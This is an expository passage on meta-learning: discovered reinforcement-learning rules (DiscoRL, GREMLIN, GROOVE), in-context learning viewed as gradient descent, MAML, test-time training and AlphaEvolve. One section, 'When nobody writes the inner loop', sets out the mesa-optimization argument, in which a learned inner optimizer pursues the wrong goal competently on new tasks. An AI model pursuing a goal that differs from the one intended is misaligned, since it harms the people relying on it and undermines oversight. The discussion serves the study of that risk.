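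$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{u\,\in\,\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat u, u_\theta)\Bigr],$$

where $u$ stands in turn for the policy and the two free vectors, $D$ measures the distance between a target and an output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two predictions with fixed meanings.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each. It tries the first action and receives a reward, and the rule outputs a target probability of 0.8 for that action. If $D$ is the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence and the agent's scores for the two actions are its only parameters, a step of size 1 raises the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.65.

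The rule network is small by current standards, with 754,778 parameters according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a PyTorch version of the released rule.

### One outer update, and how to afford it

The outer loop adjusts the rule's weights $\eta$ to increase the return of the agents it trains:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \eta}\right].$$

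The first factor measures how the agent's weights affect its return $J$, and the second measures how the rule affects those weights.

In the example, suppose the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The agent's expected return then equals its probability of choosing the first action, which is 0.65 after the update. A slightly higher target would have raised this probability by about 0.46 times the increase in the target, so the outer gradient with respect to the target is $+0.46$. Backpropagation propagates this gradient back to the weights that produced the target.

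In a second game, where only the other action earns a reward, the same target has an outer gradient of $-0.46$. If the rule always gave the first action a target of 0.8, the two gradients would cancel. But the first action earns a reward in only one of the games, and the rule receives the rewards as inputs, so it can learn to output a high target after a reward and a low one otherwise, which helps in both games.

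DiscoRL ran this process with 128 agents for its first rule and 206 for its second. Each agent played its own game, and all shared one rule. As with the LSTM optimizer of 2016, the outer loop backpropagates through a limited window of inner updates, so the rule changes many times during an agent's lifetime. The window doesn't cover most of an update's later effects, so the search can have short-horizon bias.

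Even for a short window, the stored intermediate results take a lot of memory. Kemaev and colleagues, who all worked on DiscoRL, describe the standard remedy, *gradient checkpointing*. The program saves only the agent's weights and optimizer state at each update, and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that update. If the intermediate results take 10 gigabytes per update and the saved state takes 1, a window of 20 updates needs 220 gigabytes without checkpointing and 30 with it. Kemaev and colleagues then change the order of differentiation to shrink the remaining 10 gigabytes of intermediate results. They also save each inner gradient, which avoids one extra backward pass per update. They measured the savings on language models, not on game-playing agents.

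DiscoRL combined the new order of differentiation with checkpointing at several levels, lower-precision arithmetic and moving parameters out of the processors' memory. The searches still took a lot of computation. The first used about 66,000 TPU core-hours (64 hours on 1,024 cores) and the second about 123,000 (60 hours on 2,048). The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. That seems little for a new algorithm, though it presumably leaves out the experiments people needed to design the agent and the outer loop.

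### Discovery games and new games

The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, came from those games plus ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. A benchmark can therefore be new for one rule and not for the other:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | *Discovery games.* Score of 13.86 | *Discovery games.* Similar score |
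| ProcGen | *New.* Better than published methods | *Discovery games.* Better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | *New.* | *Discovery games.* Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter (survival game) | *New.* Competitive | *New.* Human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | *New.* Third place on a 2021 contest's leaderboard | *New.* Better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | *New.* | *New.* Close to the best result, from DeepMind's MuZero |

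The score of 13.86 is an *interquartile mean*, the average after removing the top and bottom quarters of the scores. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 beat every published hand-designed rule in the comparison, but on the same games used to discover it. Every test agent started from scratch, so no playing skill carried over from the search, though the rule itself could have specialised in Atari. Researchers have also spent years refining their own algorithms on Atari, which makes the comparison less lopsided.

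The results on new games are stronger evidence that the rule is general. The NetHack result is perhaps the most striking, since the game looks nothing like an Atari game and the agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards to guide it. But all of these benchmarks are games with a fixed list of actions, and *[Paper Notes]* points out that they don't establish the same success in robotics or other continuous control.

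Disco103's gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are weak evidence of transfer, because the rule was discovered partly on those games. Only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules, and Disco103 did better on all three. Oh and colleagues (2025) conclude that the rule improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. Comparing the two searches can't fully separate these causes, since the second also used nearly twice as many core-hours.

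DiscoRL's free predictions also differed from ordinary value estimates. They often spiked before large rewards and carried information about how random the agent's future choices would be. Changing the predictions for later steps strongly affected the targets for earlier ones, so this rule had come to bootstrap too.

### Other ways to find a rule

LPG and DiscoRL use the outer gradient, which is only one way to search for a learning rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods. Their baseline was a neural network trained to act as the rule, using the outer gradient for LPG and evolution strategies for everything else. They also tried *distillation*, which trains a second network, either the same size or with layers half as wide, to imitate the first one's outputs on made-up inputs. In addition, they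 distilled rules into mathematical formulas and asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write new rules as code, starting from a hand-designed one.

They applied these methods to different parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. LPO is a learned version of the term that discourages large policy changes in PPO, a widely used algorithm. OPEN is a learned optimizer with extra inputs, such as how far training has progressed and how inactive each neuron is, and "No Features" is a simpler optimizer without them. They meta-trained these three on either a simulated walking robot or four simplified Atari games, then meta-tested them on tasks that included other robots, pole balancing and a survival game. They meta-trained LPG on grid worlds and meta-tested it on the simplified Atari games.

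| Learned part | Main findings |
|---|---|
| LPO | Language model worst on the training tasks, best on new ones; distillation often helped slightly on new tasks |
| No Features | Language model best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Language model and formulas failed badly; same-size distillation sometimes helped a little |
| OPEN with memory | Distillation did poorly; language model best on new tasks |
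| LPG | Both sizes of distilled network had higher average scores, with more uncertainty |

The language model's rules probably transferred well because they differed so little from existing algorithms. Its LPO rules stayed close to PPO, and its best optimizer with memory was nearly the same as Adam. The rules also had an advantage on tasks that were supposed to be new, because they used learning rates that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for the starting algorithm in each test environment. The model, o3-mini, couldn't make good use of OPEN's many inputs, even with explanations of what they meant. Current language models are far stronger, so this result may be out of date.

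Goldie and colleagues recommend a language model when the rule has few, easily understood inputs and there is a good algorithm to start from, and a trained network when there are many inputs. For most networks, they also suggest trying same-size distillation, which needs no further interaction with the environment. Distilling into formulas showed little benefit, contrary to earlier suggestions that simple formulas should generalise better.

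They ran each meta-training only once because of the compute it required. Their error bars cover 16 repeats of agent training with the same rule, so the bars don't show how much repeating the meta-training would change the ranking.

### Sixteen random games

A search for a general rule needs many games, and people have made only so many. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to generate them with random neural networks. A game's state is a list of 32 numbers between $-1$ and 1. The agent chooses one of four actions, a network with fixed random weights computes the next state, and the episode ends after 128 steps. The reward is

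$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(s_{t+1}).$$

The first term subtracts half a point whenever the agent's action differs from that of the *anchor*, a randomly generated strategy. In the second term, another random network $f$ scores the next state between $-1$ and 1.

Many random games would presumably be useless for training, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed only if two agents trained with a standard algorithm both beat the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. Gaspard then ran DiscoRL's procedure, starting from random rule weights, on sixteen games picked from the first 48 that passed. The search used 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57 needed to reach its best rule. Agents trained for 100,000 to a million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million in DiscoRL.

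On all sixteen games, new agents did better with the resulting rule than with the random rule the search had started from. They closed between 88 and 98 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, depending on the group of games. On four more random games that the search hadn't used, they closed 96 per cent. The gains on games made by people were less even:

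| Game | Starting rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on its starting rule in every game, but closed between 19 per cent (Space Invaders) and 65 per cent (Acrobot) of the gap between that rule and DQN. Disco103's scores here don't reflect its full strength, because the agents were small networks that received the console's memory instead of images and trained for 4 million steps.

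Because the search ran only once, GREMLIN shows that random games can produce a useful rule, but not that they usually do. The five agents per game all used the same rule, so their scores give some idea of how reliable that rule is, but not of how often a search would find a useful one. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the starting rule's average.

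The experiment also lacks a comparison with other games that take little compute. A search of the same length on simple grid worlds might have done as well, which would mean that the random networks contributed little to the result. Gaspard proposes this comparison, and another between repeating a fixed set of games and supplying new ones throughout.

### What the environments put into the rule

GREMLIN's games give the agent a reward at every step that depends partly on whether its last action matched the anchor, so an agent can do fairly well by learning which action is rewarded immediately. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent must swing a jointed arm to build up momentum, and it loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the goal within 500,000 steps, by which time DQN was close to its final score. Four of the five GREMLIN agents had learned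 the task by 4 million steps. Gaspard suggests that the generated games may contain too few examples of long-term planning. That fits the result, but the much smaller amount of meta-training could also explain it.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues (2020) offer some support for the idea. LPG transferred to Atari much better when its training environments included the chains with delayed rewards. But the experiments compared only three sets of environments, and the sets differed in both how many environments they contained and what kind.

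Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, separated the effect of the number of training environments from the effect of their design. They meta-trained LPG on random sets of grid worlds, varying the number in each set, and tested it on simplified Atari games. Larger sets produced better rules, but five hand-designed grid worlds with chance and delayed consequences produced a better rule than 64 random ones. Mazes and similar structures are rare among random grid worlds, so even dozens of these worlds may include few hard problems.

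Their method, GROOVE, looks for useful levels automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C on the same level, and takes the difference in their final returns:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{A2C}) - V(\text{learned rule}).$$

Levels with high regret go into a buffer, and the search returns to them. For example, if A2C earns 0.9 on a maze and the learned rule earns 0.3, the regret is the difference, 0.6, and the maze is worth repeating. If both earn 0.1, the level may be too hard. Measuring regret against perfect play worked less well, perhaps because it favours levels that no algorithm could learn in the available time. GROOVE's average score was higher than LPG's on 39 Atari games, lower on 17 and equal on one, although both rules were learned entirely in grid worlds.

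Using A2C this way brings a hand-designed algorithm back into the search. The outer loop concentrates on levels that A2C can solve, so it spends less time on levels that A2C cannot solve but another rule might. GREMLIN's screening has a similar effect, and Gaspard notes that the screening may favour DQN, which is closely related to the algorithm used for it.

The games used to discover Disco103 have one learner each, so selection could not prepare the rule for a partner that was also learning. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested it with such partners. In one navigation task, a team trained with Disco103 improved its return by 1.07. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The improvement had come from the partner and from habits that worked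 only for that pair.

Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's agents scored 2.99 and Disco103's scored 9.96, which Luo and Li present as a clear advantage for the discovered rule. Judging by the changes they report over training, untrained agents scored about 13 with the same partners. Training with either rule therefore made the agents worse at cooperating with unfamiliar partners, though their scores fell less with Disco103.

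## Networks that learn while they run

In DiscoRL, one network plays the game and another computes how the player's weights should change. A single network can also do both jobs, and the inner loop is then that network running on a new task. The network can keep its weights fixed and store what it learns in its *activations*, the signals that pass between its units. It can also keep changing its weights as it runs.

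### Learning with fixed weights

In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained recurrent networks to learn through their activations. At each step, a network received an input $x$ and the correct answer for the previous $x$, and had to output $f(x)$ for some function $f$ from a family. After a number of examples, a new function replaced the old one. The outer loop adjusted the weights by gradient descent to reduce the error across all the functions. Fixed weights can't store a function that keeps changing, so a network could do well only by inferring the current function from the answers and holding it in its activations.

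Younger and colleagues examined that memory. On the sixteen Boolean functions, the network needed about ten examples to learn a new function, and its memory cells held a four-digit binary code for that function. On a family with three continuous coefficients, the memory held three continuous values. The learning procedure that the outer loop found for quadratic functions of two variables worked, but it needed 30 to 35 examples. Six exact examples would be enough in principle, because such a function has six coefficients.

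In November 2016, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Both gave a recurrent network its last action and the resulting reward as extra inputs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the network's weights to maximise the total reward over a whole task. The network started each new task with a blank memory.

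One of Wang and colleagues' experiments used a bandit with eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5 and nine arms gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 gave 5. The best arm changed at random from task to task. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm can only try the others one at a time, which earns 11 on average. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average on its first pull, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others, but then earns 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network used this second strategy, which was stored in its weights, and kept track of the current task's best arm in its activations.

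When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs on simpler bandit tasks, its performance fell to chance. This is good evidence that the network was learning from the rewards during the task.

Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, the strategy that the evolved rule on the Heidelberg chip had matched. These are some of the total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits:

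| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did about as well as the Gittins index except on the longest and largest task, where it earned 5 per cent less. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy from recorded examples, and it performed as well as the strategy did. So the network could run a better learning procedure than the one the outer loop had found.

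Wang and colleagues also ran the test that the chip experiments lacked. They trained networks on structured bandits, in which the two arms' reward probabilities add up to 1, and tested them on bandits with independent arms. These networks did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Networks trained on independent arms were likewise at a disadvantage on structured bandits, so both kinds had specialised in the family they were trained on.

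The outer loop also didn't always find a good learner. In a harder task, the network had to discover from a single trial which of two unfamiliar images earned a reward. With the best settings and the better of two architectures, 43 per cent of the training runs reached top performance.

### Does a language model optimise as it reads?

*In-context learning* in large language models follows the same pattern. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as words with their translations, the model can often do the task on a new input without any change to its weights. Training on text is the outer loop, and processing the prompt is the inner loop. The variety of the training text usually takes the place of a designed task family.

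These models are *transformers*, which pass a prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. A popular theory is that the layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

A small calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$ using a line $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error gives

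$$w = \alpha\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad wx = \sum_i y_i\,(\alpha x_i\, x).$$

Attention in its simplest form also computes a weighted sum. Each earlier item contributes a *value*, and its weight is the product of its *key* and the current item's *query*. If the value is $y_i$, the key is $\alpha x_i$ and the query is $x$, the two sums are identical. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the correct answer for $x = 3$ is 6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one such layer predicts 3, and a second layer that takes another step predicts 4.5.

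Several results extend this calculation. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that some transformers with $L$ layers of ordinary attention carry out exactly $L$ steps of a form of gradient descent on a classification problem. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) constructs attention weights that imitate REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, when the prompt contains earlier attempts and their scores. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

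These are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. There is some evidence that training does find them in simple cases. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the best weights for a simplified transformer on linear regression carry out one step of gradient descent with an adjusted step size for each direction. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes a result in which ordinary attention, trained from random weights, came to approximate a predictor based on gradient descent.

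In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove, more generally, that adding context to a transformer block has the same effect on its output as leaving the context out and changing the weights of the layer after attention. Suppose attention passes on 1 without the context and 1.5 with it, and the next weight is 2. Adding the context raises the result from 2 to 3, and so would changing the weight to 3 without the context. Adding the context one token (a word or part of a word) at a time gives a series of such weight changes, which the researchers write as steps of gradient descent.

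This is weak evidence that the model optimises anything. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can write any series of weight changes as gradient descent by choosing a suitable loss for each step. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The equivalent change also depends on the input, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all inputs. However, Dherin and colleagues show that for simplified attention with specially chosen weights, the changes amount to one real step of gradient descent on the squared error.

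*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a different procedure, in which a hand-built transformer computes the least-squares answer directly. In the example above, it would divide $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ by $\sum x_i^2 = 5$ to get $w = 2$, and correctly predict 6 without a series of steps. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Its own trained networks had too few layers for a fair comparison, so it doesn't settle that question.

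*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. It found that the two changed the model's outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give the most detailed evidence against a single explanation in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and served as a task, and they varied the number of chains.

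When trained on few chains, the network memorised their probabilities in its weights, and used the sequence to recognise which chain's probabilities to retrieve. When trained on many, it used attention to find earlier occurrences of the current state and counted the states that had followed them. If state A had occurred four times and B had followed it three times, the network would give B a probability of about three quarters. Neither the retrieval nor the counting reduces a loss step by step.

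Unlike memorising, counting works on new chains. When trained on an intermediate number of chains, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising, which lowered the training loss but made its predictions on new chains worse. Any outer loop can overfit in this way when it trains on a small set of tasks.

Large language models may use another mechanism. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that learning from a few examples in larger models depends mainly on a small number of attention heads that carry a compact code for the task. This code resembles the four-digit one in Younger and colleagues' network. Gradient descent is therefore one of several ways transformers can learn from a prompt. Small transformers can carry it out, but nobody has established it as the general explanation for large language models.

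### MAML: a starting point for learning

The other approach is to let the weights change and have the outer loop choose where they start. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the best-known method of this kind, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). On each task $i$, the inner loop takes one or more ordinary gradient steps from the shared starting weights $\theta$:

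$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to reduce the average of $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$, the loss after the inner step. The starting weights can perform poorly as long as they improve quickly.

Two parabolas show how much this matters. The tasks are to minimise $x^2/2$, which is gentle and has its lowest point at 0, and $2(x-1)^2$, which is steep and has its lowest point at 1. The inner loop takes one step with $\alpha = 0.2$. This step removes 20 per cent of the distance to the lowest point on the gentle task and 80 per cent on the steep one. From a starting point $x$, the summed loss after the step is therefore

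$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8x)^2 + 2\bigl(0.2(x-1)\bigr)^2 = 0.32x^2 + 0.08(x-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.2$. Without the inner step, the best single point for both tasks is $x = 0.8$.

| Starting point | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |

The best starting point for learning has more than three times the loss of the joint solution before the step, but less than a third of it afterwards. This starting point is close to the gentle task's lowest point because the step makes little progress on that task, but covers most of the distance on the steep task from almost anywhere. With two inner steps, the best starting point moves even closer to 0, to about 0.015.

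The middle row is where MAML ends up if it leaves out the second derivatives, a shortcut mentioned earlier. The true outer gradient is

$$0.8\cdot(0.8x) + 0.2\cdot 0.8(x-1).$$

The factors 0.8 and 0.2 in front measure how much of a change in the starting point remains after the inner step. The shortcut replaces both with 1, so it ignores that the inner step corrects most of any change on the steep task. It arrives at 0.5, which is better than the joint solution but worse than the true optimum.

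### A language model that trains on what it reads

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to long texts in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. A standard transformer attends to every earlier token each time it predicts a new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Their method, TTT-E2E, limits attention to about the last 8,000 tokens. To retain information from further back, the model keeps training on the text as it reads.

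The inner loss is the one that language models normally train on, $\ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t)$, where $p_W(x_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $W$ gives to the token that actually comes next. After every batch of $b$ tokens, about 1,000 in the main experiments, the model takes a gradient step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The outer loss is the average loss over the whole text, with each batch scored before the model trains on it:

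$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The outer loop reduces this over many texts by adjusting the starting weights $W_0$, with gradients that pass through all the inner steps. A text of 128,000 tokens has about 128 inner steps. Each text is a task here, whereas MAML needs a large collection of datasets because it treats each dataset as one task.

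One could also train a language model in the usual way and then let it continue training as it reads. This is like starting from $x = 0.8$ in the parabola example, because ordinary training looks for weights that are good without any further learning. Tandon and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small transformer with no attention. Continuing to train from ordinary weights helped only slightly. When the starting weights had been trained for further learning, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

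For stability, the only weights that change during reading are in feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters. TTT-E2E had a lower average loss than full attention at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it also processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Two popular recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer.

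Most of this advantage is on early tokens, and it already appears in the first 1,000, before the model has taken any inner step, so not all of it comes from learning during reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because the starting weights only have to suit the next batch, while ordinary weights have to suit everything that might follow. The learning seems to matter more later in the text, where a model with the same short attention window but no learning falls far behind.

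TTT-E2E's inner steps keep the general sense of a text, but the model is poor at recalling exact details. In one test, it had to retrieve a number from a text of 128,000 tokens. Full attention succeeded 86 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E only 5 per cent, the same as short-window attention without learning. The 8,000-token window covers about 6 per cent of the text, so TTT-E2E apparently found the number only when it was inside the window.

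Training is also slow. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention, partly because standard fast attention software can't compute gradients of gradients. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times as fast, but most of a language model's training uses short texts. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary trained model and using their method only for the last part of training, though they didn't test this.

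### Learning from wrong answers

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) used the same two loops to combine several attempts at a problem. Its method, TTT-Consolidate, starts with a question and a set of solutions, usually eight, written by language models. The inner loop trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make these solutions more probable. The model then answers the question without the solutions in its prompt. The outer loop adjusts the adapter's starting weights so that the final answer resembles a good solution written by a stronger model.

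In TTT-E2E the inner and outer losses measure the same thing, but here they differ. The inner loss rewards imitating the attempts, even if they are all wrong, while the outer loss rewards a good solution. The method can work only if the outer loop finds starting weights from which imitating flawed attempts leads to better answers.

To some extent it did. These are average scores across ten mathematics and science benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters:

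| Attempts supplied | TTT-Consolidate | Best method that reads the attempts in its prompt | Same model thinking at length, without attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight wrong | 41% | 20% | 47% |
| A minority right | 58% | 35% | 47% |

TTT-Consolidate benefits much more from the attempts than the methods that read them do. But if every attempt is wrong, the model does better by ignoring them and thinking for up to 16,000 tokens. The clear benefit is in the second row, where a few attempts are right but majority voting would usually fail.

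Wu and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. To check whether TTT-Consolidate merely counts final answers, they took sets in which most attempts were right and swapped the right and wrong answers, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Scores for methods that read the attempts fell by as much as 64 points, while TTT-Consolidate's fell by 5 to 17. They also trained a separate adapter on each attempt and took a vote among the resulting answers. This scored 10 points lower than training one adapter on all the attempts together, so combining the attempts before answering seems to help.

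With the same number of attempts, TTT-Consolidate needs about a third more computation than the methods that read the attempts. But on a smaller model, with only wrong attempts, it scored 24 per cent using eight attempts, while the other methods scored at most 7 per cent using sixteen attempts and 50 per cent more computation. Both models were small by current standards, so it isn't clear how much a leading model would gain.

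### When nobody writes the inner loop

People wrote the inner loss for MAML and both forms of test-time training, so anyone can look up what the inner loop is reducing, but nobody wrote one for the bandit learners or in-context learning. Hubinger and colleagues discussed the risks of leaving the inner objective to be learned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the outer-loop search the *base optimizer*, and if it produces a network that itself runs an optimisation, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. They call the problem of making the network's objective agree with the intended one *inner alignment*.

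The argument for concern goes roughly like this:

1. The outer loop selects weights by their score and doesn't check how the network achieves it.
2. On varied tasks, a network that searches for good actions may score better than one with fixed responses, so training may produce such a search.
3. A search needs some standard for what counts as good, and this standard also comes out of training.
4. Several standards can lead to the same actions, and therefore the same score, on every training task.
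5. On a new task they may lead to different actions, and the network may then pursue the wrong goal competently.

The eleven-armed bandit illustrates the fourth step. A network could search for the arm that pays most, or for the arm that the eleventh arm points to. During training these are always the same arm, so the outer loop can't favour one goal over the other. If the eleventh arm began to point to a bad arm, a network with the first goal would switch to another arm after one low payment, while a network with the second goal would keep pulling the bad one.

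One reply is that most networks may not optimise anything. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that image classifiers generally don't, although training optimises them. Gibson and colleagues' transformer counted or looked things up, and neither procedure needs a goal. But a network can go wrong outside its training tasks without having a wrong goal. Gibson and colleagues' memorising network failed on new chains even as its training loss improved. A network that searches for ways to reach a wrong goal might do more damage, though.

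Another reply is to train on more varied tasks. If the eleventh arm were sometimes misleading during training, the two goals would earn different rewards and the outer loop could distinguish them. This should help, as more chains did for Gibson and colleagues. But it works only for differences that occur in the training tasks, and designers can't anticipate every situation.

It's also hard to tell from behaviour whether a network is searching. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a task in which each first choice usually, but not always, led to a particular second stage. When an unusual transition led to a reward, an agent acting from simple habit would repeat its first choice, while one that planned would switch to the choice more likely to reach the rewarded stage. The network switched, even though the algorithm that trained it does no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that this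 pattern has other possible explanations.

The transformers that approximate gradient descent are the best evidence here that training can produce an inner optimisation. Their apparent objective, fitting the examples in the prompt, matches their training objective. None of these experiments found a network optimising a conflicting objective, so the evidence for the second step of the argument is stronger than the evidence for the fifth.

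Designers who write the inner loss by hand still can't fully predict from it how the model will behave. In TTT-Consolidate, the inner loss rewards copying wrong solutions, yet the model often answers correctly afterwards because the outer loop set its starting weights.

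## Programs rewritten by language models

In nearly all cases so far, a person wrote the program in the inner loop and the outer loop only set its numbers. An outer loop that uses a large language model can also change the program's text. It keeps a collection of programs, has the model edit one of them, runs the edited program and uses its score to decide what to edit next.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines using millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

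### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks that may change. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. Each cycle then has six steps:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a program to improve, the parent, from a database of earlier programs and their scores. It also draws a few others as inspiration.
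2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of passages to find in the parent and the text to replace them with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit to get a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. It can begin with easy tests, so that weak programs never reach the slow ones.
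6. The child goes into the database with its scores.

If step 1 always drew the top program, the search could get stuck on variations of one idea. The database therefore uses ideas from two older methods. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best in each cell, so a short program can stay in the database even if a longer one scores better. *Island* models keep several populations apart and occasionally exchange good programs between them.

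The parts fit the two loops as follows:

| Part of AlphaEvolve | Role in the two loops |
|---|---|
| Text of the marked blocks | Hyper-parameters (one version is one individual) |
| Running the program inside `evaluate` | Inner loop |
| Scores | Fitness |
| Database, prompt and language model | Outer-loop optimizer |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, also describes the evaluator as a fitness function. The language model replaces the mutation and crossover steps of a genetic algorithm. Its weights stay fixed during the search, so the search's findings are stored in the database and reach the model through the prompt. This outer loop therefore depends on in-context learning.

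### Text in place of numbers

In the L2L version of the parabola example, an individual was a value of $\alpha$. In AlphaEvolve it would be a piece of code:

```python
def step(x, slope):
    return x - 0.26 * slope
```

A search over numbers can only replace the 0.26, while a search over text can also change the formula, add a second measurement of the slope or call a library. But text has no fixed list of dimensions, so the outer loop can't fit a Gaussian to the best individuals, and it has no derivative to follow. Random changes to the characters would nearly always produce a program that doesn't run.

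A language model makes the search practical because it was trained on a lot of code and mostly proposes programs that are plausible solutions. Its proposals are strongly biased towards the kinds of program people write, and by the no-free-lunch argument some such bias is necessary. The model also receives the code and the results of running it, whereas most of L2L's optimizers receive only parameters and scores.

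The user has to decide whether the text should describe the solution itself, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues used a search program for their best-known result, on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice reduces the 64 to 7 × 7 = 49. Finding a better method amounts to writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of fewer simple pieces, one for each multiplication.

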